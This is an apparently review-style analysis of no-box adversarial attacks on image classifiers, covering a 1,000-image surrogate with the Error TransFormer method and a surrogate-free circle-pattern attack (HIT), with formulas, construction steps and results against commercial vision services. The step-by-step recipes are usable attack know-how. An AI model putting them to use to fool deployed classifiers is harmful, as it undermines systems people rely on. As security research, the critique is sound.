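Two networks can have identical probe scores and still differ in this respect. Suppose the surrogate's early features are a reversible mixture of the target's, φₛ(x) = Mφₜ(x), where M is an invertible matrix. Any weighted sum of the target's features then has an exact equivalent among the surrogate's, because the weights can undo M. The best possible probe accuracy is therefore the same for both. The attacker, however, minimises

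‖φₛ(x′) − φₛ(x_g)‖² = ‖M( φₜ(x′) − φₜ(x_g) )‖²

and M does not drop out of this distance. If it makes one feature ten times stronger and another ten times weaker, the distance gives the first 10,000 times as much weight as the second. Each pixel feeds many features, so the heavily weighted ones largely decide which way it moves, and the target may depend on the others.

Asano and colleagues saw something like this in practice. One of their single-image networks had learned many edge detectors and another mostly point-like patterns, yet the two had about the same first-layer probe accuracy. They also froze the first two layers of a network trained on one photograph and retrained the rest on all of ImageNet. The resulting network classified 52.5% of images correctly, compared with 59.4% for a fully trained network and 42.6% when the frozen layers were random. The frozen layers clearly helped,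 but the later layers had been trained to work with them. In an attack, the target's later layers have not been trained to work with the attacker's surrogate.

Checking that the altered picture has moved close to the guide inside the surrogate doesn't help either, because Sabour and colleagues could do much the same in networks that had learned nothing. With a budget of 25/255, they reduced the distance near the output to 5% of its original value both in trained Caffenet and in a version with random orthonormal parameters. In the second convolutional layer, they reduced it to 45% in the trained network and 58% in the random one.

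Direct evidence would come from applying the same perturbations to the early layers of both models and comparing how their features change. Sun and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their second claim depends mostly on whether the attack transfers.

### The attack from 1,000 images

Their surrogate is a ResNet-18 with only one block in each of its four stages, which leaves it less capacity to memorise its training data. They train it from random parameters on ordinary classification, using 1,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set for 500 passes. Following Asano and colleagues, they alter the pictures heavily and at random, with new alterations in each pass.

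The surrogate is nearly useless as a classifier. It labels 96.38% of its training images correctly but only 2.36% of new ones. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so the surrogate has learned something about the classes. A ResNet-18 trained on the full training set, however, reaches 63.24%.

The team then computed adversarial examples on this surrogate with a perturbation budget of 0.1, using two attacks. The first was the standard attack on the surrogate's output. The second attacked its first layer, which seems to mean the first block, by pulling each picture's features towards a guide's, with Euclidean distance as d. They tested the examples on seven ImageNet models. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, with an output attack on the full-data surrogate for comparison. All three attacks use projected gradient descent.

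| Target | Clean images | Small surrogate, output | Small surrogate, early layers | Full-data surrogate, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 67.43 | 49.01 | 22.93 | 12.43 |
| Inception v3 | 64.36 | 52.26 | 31.07 | 28.15 |
| ResNet-152 | 74.21 | 60.71 | 34.71 | 16.54 |
| DenseNet | 73.34 | 57.92 | 36.20 | 12.61 |
| SENet | 51.28 | 27.94 | 13.08 | 7.09 |
| Wide ResNet | 73.22 | 60.18 | 32.16 | 13.33 |
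| MobileNet | 65.06 | 44.20 | 16.65 | 9.64 |
| Average | 66.99 | 50.31 | 26.69 | 14.25 |

With the same small surrogate and the same budget, the output attack turned about 25% of the targets' correct answers into wrong ones, and the early-layer attack about 60%. The attack using the full-data surrogate reached 79%. The early-layer attack beat the output attack on every target, and against Inception v3 it came within three percentage points of the full-data attack.

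This is good evidence that a surrogate need not classify well. A network's accuracy depends on all its layers, so poor late layers can ruin the accuracy even when the early layers are useful. The result also fits the success of the plain auto-encoders in the 2020 no-box paper.

The gap between the two attacks is partly due to the method, though. Adding momentum improved the output attack from 50.31% to 40.69% but hardly changed the early-layer attack, which went from 26.69% to 26.17%. With momentum in both, the advantage of the early layers shrinks from about 24 percentage points to 14.5. The attacks also have different goals, since the output attack pushes the surrogate away from the correct label and the early-layer attack pulls the picture towards a guide.

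The weak result of TAP, the inner-layer attack that Li and colleagues tried on their small classifiers, is harder to reconcile with the argument. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that TAP disturbs all the inner layers at once and still uses the classification output, so it is not a clean test of early layers. The classifiers had also trained on far fewer images and classes than the 1,000-image surrogate. Even so, the result suggests that using a small classifier's inner layers is not enough by itself, and that the choice of layer and the training also matter.

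### Which layers, and how to train them

Sun and colleagues compared layers by applying the same attack at different points on the surrogate: the pooling layer before the first block, each of the four blocks and the final fully connected layer. These tests, like those of augmentation, surrogate design and training without labels described below, include Error TransFormer (ETF), their method for offsetting the remaining mismatch between surrogate and target. The first block was enough for a strong attack, and later blocks brought no improvement. Examples made at the fully connected layer transferred much less well. Because only the layer changed, these results remove much of the doubt about the output comparison.

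This also fits the idea that the best layer is the last one the two networks share. Surrogates trained on all of ImageNet do best around the middle, while one trained on 1,000 images gains nothing from going past its first block. The team also applied two existing attacks on inner features to the small surrogate, without ETF, and they did about as well as the simple early-layer attack, which had left an average accuracy of 26.69%. The intermediate level attack was slightly stronger, leaving 24.63%. The Activation Attack, introduced by Inkawhich and colleagues (2019) in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, left 26.81%.

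Training quality mattered a good deal. The targets kept 35.50% accuracy without augmentation and 17.37% with it. If any network with the right architecture were enough, as Sabour and colleagues' random networks might suggest, augmentation should have made little difference. A surrogate with untrained early layers would have been a more decisive control, but the team did not report one.

The surrogate's design mattered less. In tests by Alecci and colleagues, attacks nearly failed when the surrogate and target had different designs. Here, small surrogates based on VGG-11 and SENet reduced the seven targets' accuracy to 19.53% and 23.61%, not far from the ResNet's 17.37%. Sharing a design with the target brought no clear benefit either. The VGG-11 surrogate reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 18.20%, while the unrelated ResNet reduced it to 14.11%. We would expect these results if networks of different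 designs learn similar early features and differ mostly in later layers.

Finally, the team trained the surrogate without labels, by a contrastive method that minimises

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ s( f(xᵢ), f(T(xᵢ)) ) / meanⱼ≠ᵢ s( f(xᵢ), f(T(xⱼ)) ) ]

Here T alters a picture at random, s measures the similarity of two outputs and n is the number of pictures. The loss falls when the network's output for a picture is similar to its output for an altered copy of that picture and different from its outputs for altered copies of other pictures. With 1,000 images, this surrogate reduced the targets' average accuracy to 18.08%, compared with 17.37% for a surrogate trained with labels on the same number of images. It reduced accuracy slightly more than the labelled version on two of the seven targets, Inception v3 and DenseNet. A surrogate trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated reduced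 average accuracy to 20.16%.

The unlabelled result is also relevant to Jalwana and colleagues' criticism that published attacks look strong because the surrogate and target share class labels. The labelled surrogate shared all 1,000 classes with its targets, but removing the labels weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. The images still came from ImageNet's validation set, so this test doesn't show how much the attack depends on their close resemblance to the targets' training data.

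## Approximation error and the method built to offset it

The early-layer attack was quite effective with a surrogate trained on 1,000 images, but less effective than an ordinary attack with a surrogate trained on the full dataset. Sun and colleagues argue that the 1,000-image surrogate could work equally well if not for approximation error, the difference between its early layers and the target's. They designed Error TransFormer (ETF), which is unrelated to the transformer architecture, to offset that error without collecting more images.

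### Why a few images leave an error

Their surrogate is based on the standard ResNet-18, which begins with 64 filters. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the 147 colour values in a 7 by 7 pixel patch, and the network applies all 64 filters at 12,544 positions in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. A thousand photographs therefore supply more than 12 million patches, many of them overlapping, to train a layer with only 9,408 weights. Deeper layers respond to larger regions and to rarer things, such as wheels or beaks, and a thousand photographs may contain only a few of each.

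The attacker cannot work out exactly which filters the target has, even from 12 million patches, because training starts from random parameters and many different sets of filters can describe edges and colours about equally well. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that some features match one to one across independently trained networks, while others match only as a group because each network combines similar information differently. Some error would therefore remain even if the attacker had the target's whole training set.

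A small training set adds to the approximation error. According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), networks trained from different random starts resemble each other more when they generalise well and diverge when they overfit. The surrogate trained on 1,000 images is heavily overfitted and mislabels nearly all new pictures.

The error also tends to grow with depth, because each layer works on the output of the one before. Let h₁ be the output of the surrogate's first layer and W₂ the weights of its second, and mark the target's versions with a t. Ignoring the nonlinear step between layers, the two second layers differ by

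W₂ᵗh₁ᵗ − W₂h₁ = W₂ᵗ(h₁ᵗ − h₁) + (W₂ᵗ − W₂)h₁

The term with h₁ᵗ − h₁ carries forward the first layer's error, and the other term adds the second layer's error. The two can partly cancel, but the attacker cannot make them cancel.

Measurements on trained networks agree with this. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared several pairs of vision models and found them most alike in their early layers. The similarity fell gradually with depth, apart from a slight rise near the output. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examined CVCL, a model trained on data recorded from an infant's point of view. Its lower layers resembled those of two models trained on much larger collections, but its fourth layer had very little in common with any of their layers. This is only a rough parallel to the no-box attacker,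 who has few images, because CVCL's training data was limited in variety rather than in number of images.

### Turning an error in the weights into a change in the picture

The attacker cannot correct the surrogate's weights without knowing the target's, because there is no "guide model" to steer them towards. Sun and colleagues point out that a change to a picture is much easier to judge than a change to the weights. It helps the attack if it makes two pictures with different labels produce similar features, and hurts if it makes them easier to tell apart. The researchers therefore looked for a way to express an error in the weights as a change in the picture.

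Write a patch of the picture as a column of values x, and the first layer's filters as the rows of a matrix W, so that the layer's output is Wx. Suppose the target's first-layer weights equal W + WA for some square matrix A. Then

(W + WA)x = Wx + WAx = W(x + Ax)

The left side is the target's first layer applied to the original patch. The right side is the surrogate's first layer applied to the patch changed by Ax. The two outputs are the same, so if the models' remaining layers are also the same, the target's response to x equals the surrogate's response to x + Ax.

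The identity comes from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020), which tries to explain why networks tend to generalise well when small changes to their parameters hardly affect the loss. The paper uses the identity to translate a change of parameters into a change of features, which it can relate to new data.

A small example has two pixels, two filters and brightness in arbitrary units. In the notation below, each inner bracket is one row of a matrix:

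W = [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and A = [[0.1, 0], [0.1, 0]]

The surrogate's first filter returns the first pixel, and its second filter returns twice the second pixel. Multiplying gives WA = [[0.1, 0], [0.2, 0]], so the target's weights are [[1.1, 0], [0.2, 2]]. For the picture x = (1, 1), the target's filters return 1.1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1.1 and 0.2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2.2. Adding Ax = (0.1, 0.1) to the picture changes it to (1.1, 1.1), for which the surrogate's filters return the same values, 1.1 and 2 × 1.1 = 2.2.

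For some targets no such A exists. Suppose both of the surrogate's filters return the first pixel, so W = [[1, 0], [1, 0]], while the target has one filter for each pixel, [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. For any A, both rows of WA equal the first row of A, so W + WA has two identical rows and cannot equal the target. Changing the picture cannot help either, because the surrogate's two outputs are equal for every picture, while the target turns (1, 0) into the outputs 1 and 0.

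A matrix A exists for every set of target weights of the same shape only if none of the surrogate's filters is a weighted sum of the others. With 64 filters of 147 values each, a trained first layer may well meet that condition. Real targets also differ from the surrogate in the number and size of their filters. To handle this, Sun and colleagues suppose that a low-rank approximation can give the two weight matrices the same dimensions. They then assume that the best A leaves no error.

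### A worst case in place of the unknown error

The attacker still does not know A, so ETF replaces the unknown change Ax with the most damaging change of limited size. Let x again be the picture under attack, x_g the guide, φ the early layers and d the distance between features. The attacker looks for

x_adv = arg min max d( φ(x_g + Δ_g), φ(x′ + Δ_s) )

The minimum is over pictures x′ within the perturbation budget ε of x. The maximum is over two disturbances, Δ_s for the altered picture and Δ_g for the guide, neither larger than a second limit τ. Without the disturbances, this is the plain early-layer attack. ETF alternates between two steps:

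1. Keep x′ fixed and change Δ_s and Δ_g, by gradient steps, so as to push the two sets of features apart.
2. Keep the disturbances fixed and change x′, also by gradient steps, so as to bring the features back together.

At the end the attacker throws both disturbances away and sends only x′ to the target.

The two-pixel example shows what the inner step computes. Suppose the starting picture is (1, 1), the guide is (0, 1), and distance is Euclidean. In the surrogate, the features are (1, 2) and (0, 2), which are 1 apart. In the target, they are (1.1, 2.2) and (0, 2), about 1.12 apart. If τ allows each pixel to move by 0.1, the worst pair of disturbances puts the surrogate's features about 1.26 apart. The attacker tries to reduce this larger distance.

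Searching against the worst case can change which picture the attacker chooses. Suppose one altered picture reduces the distance to 0.2, but a permitted disturbance can raise it back to 0.9. A second picture reduces the distance only to 0.3, but no permitted disturbance raises it above 0.5. The plain attack would choose the first picture, while ETF would choose the second because that picture's features stay fairly close to the guide's even if the target's filters differ somewhat from the surrogate's.

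Sun and colleagues describe this as attacking a model with a reduced approximation error. This is generous, because the surrogate's weights never change and the search gives no information about the real A. ETF leaves the error in place but makes the altered picture less sensitive to it.

### Gaps in the derivation

Sun and colleagues discuss whether a suitable A exists, but the derivation has other gaps. These gaps follow from the mathematics, and the experiments do not measure how much each one matters.

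One gap in the derivation is its assumption that everything after the first layer is identical in the two models. A network's second layer is trained together with its first, so the two layers cannot be compared separately. Suppose the target has the surrogate's two filters from the worked example in the opposite order, [[0, 2], [1, 0]], and a second layer rearranged to match. The two networks then compute the same function, and there is no error to offset. But if the later layers must be equal, the identity requires A = [[−1, 2], [0.5, −1]], which turns the picture (1, 1) into (2, 0.5). The derivation treats a harmless reordering as a very large error. It also leaves out real differences in the later convolutions of the block under attack.

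Convolution causes a different problem, because the identity holds for one patch at a time and neighbouring patches share pixels. If the same two filters slide along a row of three pixels, (1, 2, 1), they cover two pixels at a time. With the A of the worked example, the left patch (1, 2) must become (1.1, 2.1), and the right patch (2, 1) must become (2.2, 1.2). The middle pixel would have to be both 2.1 and 2.2, so no single changed picture reproduces the target's features. In a standard ResNet-18, a typical pixel belongs to about 12 patches. The first layer also has more than 800,000 outputs for about 150,000 input values, so changing the picture can produce only a small part of the feature changes that changing the weights could.

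Nothing ensures that Ax stays within the limit τ, either. Its size depends on the picture as well as the error, and doubling every pixel value doubles it. Nearly identical filters make it much larger. If the surrogate's filters are [[1, 0], [1, 0.01]] and the target's are [[1, 0], [0, 1]], a suitable A exists, but it changes the second pixel of the picture (1, 0) from 0 to −100. The paper gives neither a value for τ nor any measurement of A, so readers cannot tell whether the disturbances cover the errors of real targets.

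Finally, the method chooses Δ_s and Δ_g separately, although a given target has only one A, which determines both. Petzka and colleagues note that for any single nonzero input, every disturbance corresponds to some A, so each disturbance is a possible error on its own. But choosing them separately allows many pairs that no single A could produce. At 224 by 224 pixels, the two disturbances contain about 300,000 adjustable values, while the error in a standard ResNet-18's first layer consists of only 9,408 numbers.

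That extra freedom matters most when the attack is going well. If the altered picture matched the guide exactly, their features would agree in every possible target, because the same A would act on both. In the two-pixel example, ETF's inner step would still push the features about 0.45 apart, so the attacker would be preparing for a difference that no target could have. This need not weaken the attack, but the derivation only motivates ETF and doesn't guarantee that it works. Experiments have to show that.

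### How much ETF gained

The table shows the average accuracy (%) of the seven target models under attack at a budget of 0.1. The columns are plain PGD and its variants with momentum (MI), input diversity (DI) and translation invariance (TI).

| Surrogate and part attacked | PGD | MI | DI | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, output | 50.31 | 40.69 | 44.15 | 49.03 |
| 1,000 images, early layers | 26.69 | 26.17 | 25.67 | 24.81 |
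| 1,000 images, early layers with ETF | 17.37 | 18.72 | 17.68 | 17.38 |
| Full training set, output | 14.25 | 13.70 | 9.74 | 12.01 |

Adding ETF to plain PGD lowered accuracy from 26.69% to 17.37%, so the attack turned 74% of correct answers wrong instead of 60%. ETF strengthened the attack on all seven targets, with gains ranging from 6.0 percentage points on MobileNet to 11.5 on DenseNet. Sun and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds, and their averages varied by about half a point, so chance does not explain the gain. When they attacked 5,000 pictures instead of 1,000, ETF lowered accuracy from 23.19% to 16.31%.

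According to the abstract, the attack success rate with one image per class is only about 3% lower than with the complete training data. This figure comes from the PGD column, where accuracy is 17.37% under ETF and 14.25% under the full-data attack, a difference of 3.12 percentage points. In relative terms, ETF leaves about 22% more correct answers than the full-data attack.

Plain PGD also gives the smallest gap in the table between ETF and the full-data surrogate. The gap is 5.0 points with momentum, 5.4 with translation invariance and 7.9 with input diversity. These variants help the full-data surrogate much more than they help ETF, whose best result is still the 17.37% accuracy from plain PGD. An attacker with the full training set would choose input diversity, which reduces the targets' accuracy to 9.74%, 7.6 points below ETF's best.

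The gap also varies widely between targets. Inception v3 kept 20.22% accuracy under ETF and 28.15% under the full-data attack, so the small surrogate produced the stronger attack by almost eight points. DenseNet kept 24.74% under ETF and 12.61% under the full-data attack, so ETF was weaker by twelve points. Without Inception v3, the average gap widens from 3.1 to 5.0 points. The gap also widens at smaller perturbation budgets. The claim is accurate for plain PGD at a budget of 0.1 on these seven models, but it understates how much missing training data weakens attacks in general.

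### Two changes at once

Comparing the plain early-layer attack with ETF does not isolate the effect of the worst-case search, because the loss also changed. The plain attack used Euclidean distance between features, while Sun and colleagues used a contrastive loss for ETF "to maximize the potential" of the method. They do not specify this loss for the attack. If it resembles the one they used for training without labels, it may have pushed the altered picture's features away from those of other pictures as well as towards those of the guide.

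The gain of 9.3 points could therefore come from the disturbances, the new loss or both. Running ETF with Euclidean distance and the plain attack with the contrastive loss would separate their effects, but the paper reports neither test.

Some of its other comparisons give indirect evidence. In one, the team also disturbed the features entering the hidden layers. The same identity applies there, with the features at layer l in place of the picture:

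(W_l + W_lA_l)φ_l(x) = W_l( φ_l(x) + A_lφ_l(x) )

Applying ETF to more layers lowered average accuracy only from 17.37% to 16.95%, and accuracy rose slightly for DenseNet and Wide ResNet. If ETF works by covering errors in the weights, the extra layers should have helped more, especially since the error grows with depth. Sun and colleagues suggest that a hidden layer is a poor place to apply the method because its features already contain errors from the surrogate's earlier weights, whereas the picture contains none. A disturbance of the picture also passes through every later layer, so it may already have most of the effect that disturbing those layers could add.

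They also tried disturbing the weights directly, using a min-max scheme other researchers had developed for training robust networks. This left the targets with 29.81% accuracy, making it a weaker attack than ETF and about three points weaker than the plain attack with no worst-case search. The paper does not say whether this test also used the contrastive loss. If it did, that loss alone cannot explain ETF's gain.

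ETF cannot make up for badly trained early layers either. When the surrogate was trained without augmentation, the attack with ETF left accuracy at 35.50%. The plain attack with a properly trained surrogate did better, lowering it to 26.69%.

### Worst-case searches on fully trained surrogates

Other attackers have used worst-case searches on surrogates with all the training data they need. Shortly after ETF, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, proposed a method called RAP. At each step it finds the small disturbance n that most weakens the current adversarial example, then improves the example with that disturbance in place. For an untargeted attack on a surrogate f, the attacker solves

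max over x′ of min over n of L( f(x′ + n), y )

where y is the correct label, L is the classification loss, and x′ and n each have their own size limit.

RAP seeks adversarial examples in broad, flat areas of high loss, because these are more likely to overlap with a high-loss area in the target model. Ordinary gradient steps can end on a narrow peak, where the surrogate's loss is high but would drop sharply if the image or the model changed slightly. The target's peak may lie a little to one side, and the attack then fails. ETF also avoids adversarial examples that a small disturbance would spoil, but it works on early features and disturbs the guide as well.

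Qin and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and disturbances of 12/255 or 16/255. RAP raised the average success rate of the basic iterative attack by 9.6 percentage points and that of the momentum attack by 16.3. They also tried to make Google's Cloud Vision service include a chosen wrong label among the ten labels it returned for each of 500 pictures. A strong combination of existing methods succeeded on 232 pictures, and adding RAP with a delayed start raised this to 342.

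These gains suggest that some of ETF's success may have little to do with the shortage of images, since a worst-case search helps by about ten points or more even when the surrogate was trained on 1.2 million images. The 3-point comparison is also less even than it looks, because Sun and colleagues used a worst-case search with the small surrogate but not with the full-data one. A full-data surrogate with RAP would probably have lowered the targets' accuracy below 14.25%.

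Later theoretical work supports the link between disturbed pictures and different models, but also shows a limit. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) relates flatness around the adversarial example to transfer between models that share an architecture but have different parameters. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which extends the RAP paper, derives an upper bound on how badly an attack can do on unknown targets. The bound depends on how well the attack works on the surrogates, how sharply the loss changes around the example, and how much the surrogates' weaknesses differ from those of the targets. Flatness improves only the second term. Zheng and colleagues therefore use several surrogates with different weaknesses and search for the worst disturbance on each.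 Sun and colleagues used one surrogate per attack, although a network that trains on 1,000 images is easy enough to train that an attacker could build several.

Searching over weights has worked better elsewhere than it did for Sun and colleagues. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) adjust a ResNet-50's weights so that it resists the current perturbation, while a penalty keeps it accurate on the clean picture. They restore the original weights before each new batch. They also learn a good starting perturbation, which accounts for an unknown part of the 26.2% gain in attack success rate they report across ten targets. The penalty may explain why their result differs from Sun and colleagues'. It can keep a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet close to a working classifier as its weights change, but it can't do this for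 a surrogate that mislabels 98% of new pictures from the start.

Preparing for the worst case does not always work best. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) compared RAP with PGN, which looks for flat areas by penalising large gradients instead of searching for the worst disturbance. RAP had a slightly higher success rate on MobileNet (89.1% against 85.9%) but a much lower one on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (23.7% against 50.7%). *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) averages the attack's expected performance over a distribution of models around the surrogate, so an unlikely model counts for less than it would in a worst-case search. An attacker with few images could similarly replace ETF's worst disturbance with an average over many random ones, which would also show whether ETF's success depends on using the worst case.

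## Whether the attacker needs a surrogate at all

Attacks based on auto-encoders or ETF require the attacker to train a surrogate. Hybrid Image Transformation (HIT), a method by Zhang and colleagues, does not use one. They call an attack truly no-box only if it uses no surrogate, no queries and no data resembling the target's training set, because attackers may be unable to get even a few samples in security-sensitive applications. HIT adds the same hand-drawn pattern to every image. It relies on networks reacting so strongly to fine detail that the wrong detail will fool almost any of them.

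### Blur, draw, add and clip

Fine detail here means brightness changes over a few pixels, such as edges and texture. In one early layer of the Inception v3 network, the team found that about three quarters of the feature maps responded more strongly to the detailed parts of an example picture than to its smooth parts. They also split each picture into a blurred version and the detail that blurring removes. With heavy blurring, ten ImageNet models classified the detail alone more accurately than the blurred version.

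HIT therefore replaces as much of a picture's fine detail as the perturbation budget allows:

1. Blur the picture x with a Gaussian filter G, 17 by 17 pixels in size, to remove its own detail.
2. Draw a set of 12 concentric circles with ordinary plotting software, shrink it, and tile copies of it in a 6 by 6 grid. This is the pattern xₚ.
3. Blur the pattern and subtract the result from the original pattern, which leaves only the pattern's fine detail.
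4. Add that detail to the blurred picture, then pull back any value that is more than ε from the original.

As a formula:

x_adv = clip( x ∗ G + λ( xₚ − xₚ ∗ G ) )

The symbol ∗ stands for applying the filter, λ sets the pattern's strength (1 by default), and "clip" is the final limit. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.50 in the picture and 0.47 after blurring, and the pattern's detail at that point is 0.40. The sum is 0.87. With a budget of 0.1, clipping reduces this to 0.60. Without the blur, the sum would be 0.90 and the final value would still be 0.60.

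A high-contrast pattern will push many pixels to the limit in this way, so the blur should matter less than the pattern. This fits the team's results at a budget of 16/255, where HIT fooled the ten models on an average of 88.67% of pictures with the blur and 84.72% without it.

### What the pattern needs

Zhang and colleagues say that the pattern should be regionally homogeneous, repeating and dense. They tested each property at 16/255.

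"Regionally homogeneous" means that neighbouring pixels change together. Noise in which all the pixels of a row shared one random sign was consistently more effective than noise with a separate random sign for each pixel, and the difference grew as the noise covered more of the picture.

Repeating the set of circles made the attack more successful. One large set fooled the models on 64.76% of pictures, a 2 by 2 grid of copies on 80.44%, and a 4 by 4 grid on 87.40%. The gains after that were small. In tests with 1 to 12 circles in each copy, success rose quickly at first, levelled off after 8 and peaked at 12.

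Circles also worked better than squares or rhombuses. The team found that circles changed the models' mid-depth features the most but did not explain why. A possible reason is that circles have edges in every direction, while squares and rhombuses each have edges in only two.

Arbitrary detail is much less effective. When the team replaced the pattern with the fine detail of ordinary photographs, such as ones of a robin or a mushroom, average success was between 26% and 39%.

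Patterns of this kind predate HIT. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) attacked classifiers with two kinds of noise that computer-graphics artists use to generate textures. Their Perlin noise gives wavy bands, and Gabor noise is a sum of many small striped patches. Patterns with randomly chosen settings fooled ImageNet classifiers on more than half of the pictures on average, far more than random noise of the same size. The best single patterns fooled a model on up to 90% of the pictures.

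Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) then tried even simpler patterns in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, on the eight architectures from the 2020 no-box paper and with the same budget of 0.1. The table gives average accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Pattern | Added to the ordinary picture | Added after removing fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 67.3 | 48.1 |
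| Horizontal stripes | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| Vertical stripes | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| Checkerboard | 25.3 | 20.8 |

A plain checkerboard was a stronger attack than the best auto-encoders, which had left 31.26% accuracy. The small classifiers in the 2020 paper, which left 81.29%, did less damage than random noise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues do not give the clean accuracy beside these figures. If they used the same pictures as Li and colleagues, random noise turned about 23% of correct answers wrong, compared with 7% for the small classifiers. This suggests that an attacker would have done better with random noise than with the small classifiers' gradients.

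Regular patterns do much better than random noise because they match a network's first-layer filters more closely. Suppose the 147 weights of a first-layer filter in ResNet-18 all have the same size and differ only in sign. If the signs of the noise are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the filter's output typically moves by about √147 ≈ 12 times the effect of changing a single input value. If the signs match the filter's, the output moves by 147 times that effect. No drawn pattern will match a real filter exactly, but stripes with roughly the right width and direction come much closer than random noise. The attacker doesn't need to see the filters, because nearly all image networks learn to detect edges.

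### How well HIT works

With a budget of 25.5/255, HIT fooled the ten models on 98.13% of pictures on average. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 68.74% for the best auto-encoder attack, but they did not rerun that attack. On each of the eight models that Li and colleagues tested, the comparison figure is exactly 100 minus the accuracy reported in the 2020 paper.

The two success rates come from different pictures and count different things. All ten models had classified HIT's 10,000 test pictures correctly, so the attack caused every error. The auto-encoder figure includes pictures that the models would have got wrong anyway, since their accuracy on clean pictures was only 87.55%. The auto-encoders turned 64% of the models' correct answers into errors, while HIT averaged 97.8% on the same eight architectures. This fairer count widens HIT's lead from 29 percentage points to about 34.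 Pictures that all ten models classify correctly are also likely to be easy, which should make them harder to attack.

At the more usual budget of 16/255, HIT still scored 88.67%, almost equal to the 88.84% of the best transfer attack in the comparison, which used a ResNet-152 trained on all of ImageNet as its surrogate. The same transfer attack scored only 65.33% with Inception v3 as its surrogate, so an attacker who chose that model would have done better using HIT's circle patterns.

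At 10/255, the team tested only classifiers that distinguish types of bird, car or aircraft. HIT fooled them on 38.85% of pictures on average, ranging from about 25% to 65% depending on the classifier. These figures include any pictures the classifiers already got wrong. The strongest competitor, a generator trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, reached 48.05%. HIT's drop from 88.67% cannot be attributed to the smaller budget alone, because the task changed too.

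The team chose the shape, number and density of the copies by testing them on the same ten models they then reported on. This hardly matters for ordinary models, since every grid from 4 by 4 to 6 by 6 gave similar results. It matters much more for defended models, because the team compared grid sizes on those models and kept the best, which a real no-box attacker could not do.

Even with that help, HIT fooled six defended models on an average of only 36.91% of pictures at 16/255. Three had been trained on adversarial examples made with several other networks, and HIT fooled these on 57%. The other three were built to filter noise out of their inner features, and HIT fooled them on 17%, though they already misclassified 12% of unaltered pictures. More recent tests suggest that robust models are generally hard to fool without inside knowledge. In *RobustBlack* (2024), black-box attacks succeeded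 on about 1% to 4% of pictures against a robust ResNet-50, even though some of them fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on most pictures. None of the attacks in that comparison used a drawn pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also sent altered pictures to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, at 16/255 and with HIT's default settings. For one picture of a fish, the service returned labels such as "Fish", "Fin" and "Seafood". For the altered version, it returned "Reptile", "Turtle", "Terrestrial Animal", "Pattern" and "Art". They show examples like this but, unlike in the earlier test on Clarifai's face recogniser, give no success rate, so the test shows only that the attack can work on a commercial service.

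### Is it texture?

The models' mistakes suggest that they classify the pattern itself as an object. Of the images that HIT made ResNet-152 misclassify, 76% received the label "shower curtain". Zhang and colleagues point out that real shower curtains in ImageNet often have repeated circles. In Co and colleagues' leading example, procedural noise also made a model classify a tabby cat as a shower curtain.

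To explain this, Zhang and colleagues draw on earlier research that found image networks to be biased towards texture over shape. The earlier researchers tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and recorded which object the network named. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that research in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that such pictures give texture an unfair advantage by spreading it over the background too. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left.

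A ResNet-50 with basic training retained 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture but kept most edges. It retained only 28% when the researchers cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but breaks up local shapes. People retained 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

This doesn't undermine HIT's results, because a network that classifies images well without texture may still misclassify them when false texture is added. But it suggests a better explanation of those results, which is that the attack may work mainly by disrupting local shapes. The "fine detail" that HIT replaces includes edges as well as texture, and rows of circles add many false edges.

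If HIT mainly disrupts local shape, newer networks may resist it better than its ten ordinary targets, which all use designs from 2018 or earlier. With modern training, a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled pictures, and a newer network, ConvNeXt V2, kept 65%. These figures don't settle the question, because shuffling a picture is too different from adding circles to it.

Sensitivity to unstructured noise also varies widely between tasks. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that many models that handle both images and text were trained without noisy images, and that Gaussian noise makes them markedly less helpful and less safe. But *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise consistently failed to make classifiers misread ballot images, even with a standard deviation of half the brightness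 range. The researchers had to change the images in blocks instead, using up to 1,000 queries to find a starting point for their attack. A voter's mark is a large dark area, so a ballot classifier probably doesn't rely much on fine detail. The claim that the wrong detail will fool almost any network may therefore hold only for tasks like ImageNet's.

Some recent attacks need no data but still need a surrogate. The attack in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) starts from random noise and uses no images, but it refines the noise by attacking a trained network. An attacker could use this method if they can download a suitable network, but not if they have to train a surrogate on a few samples.

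### What a successful surrogate proves

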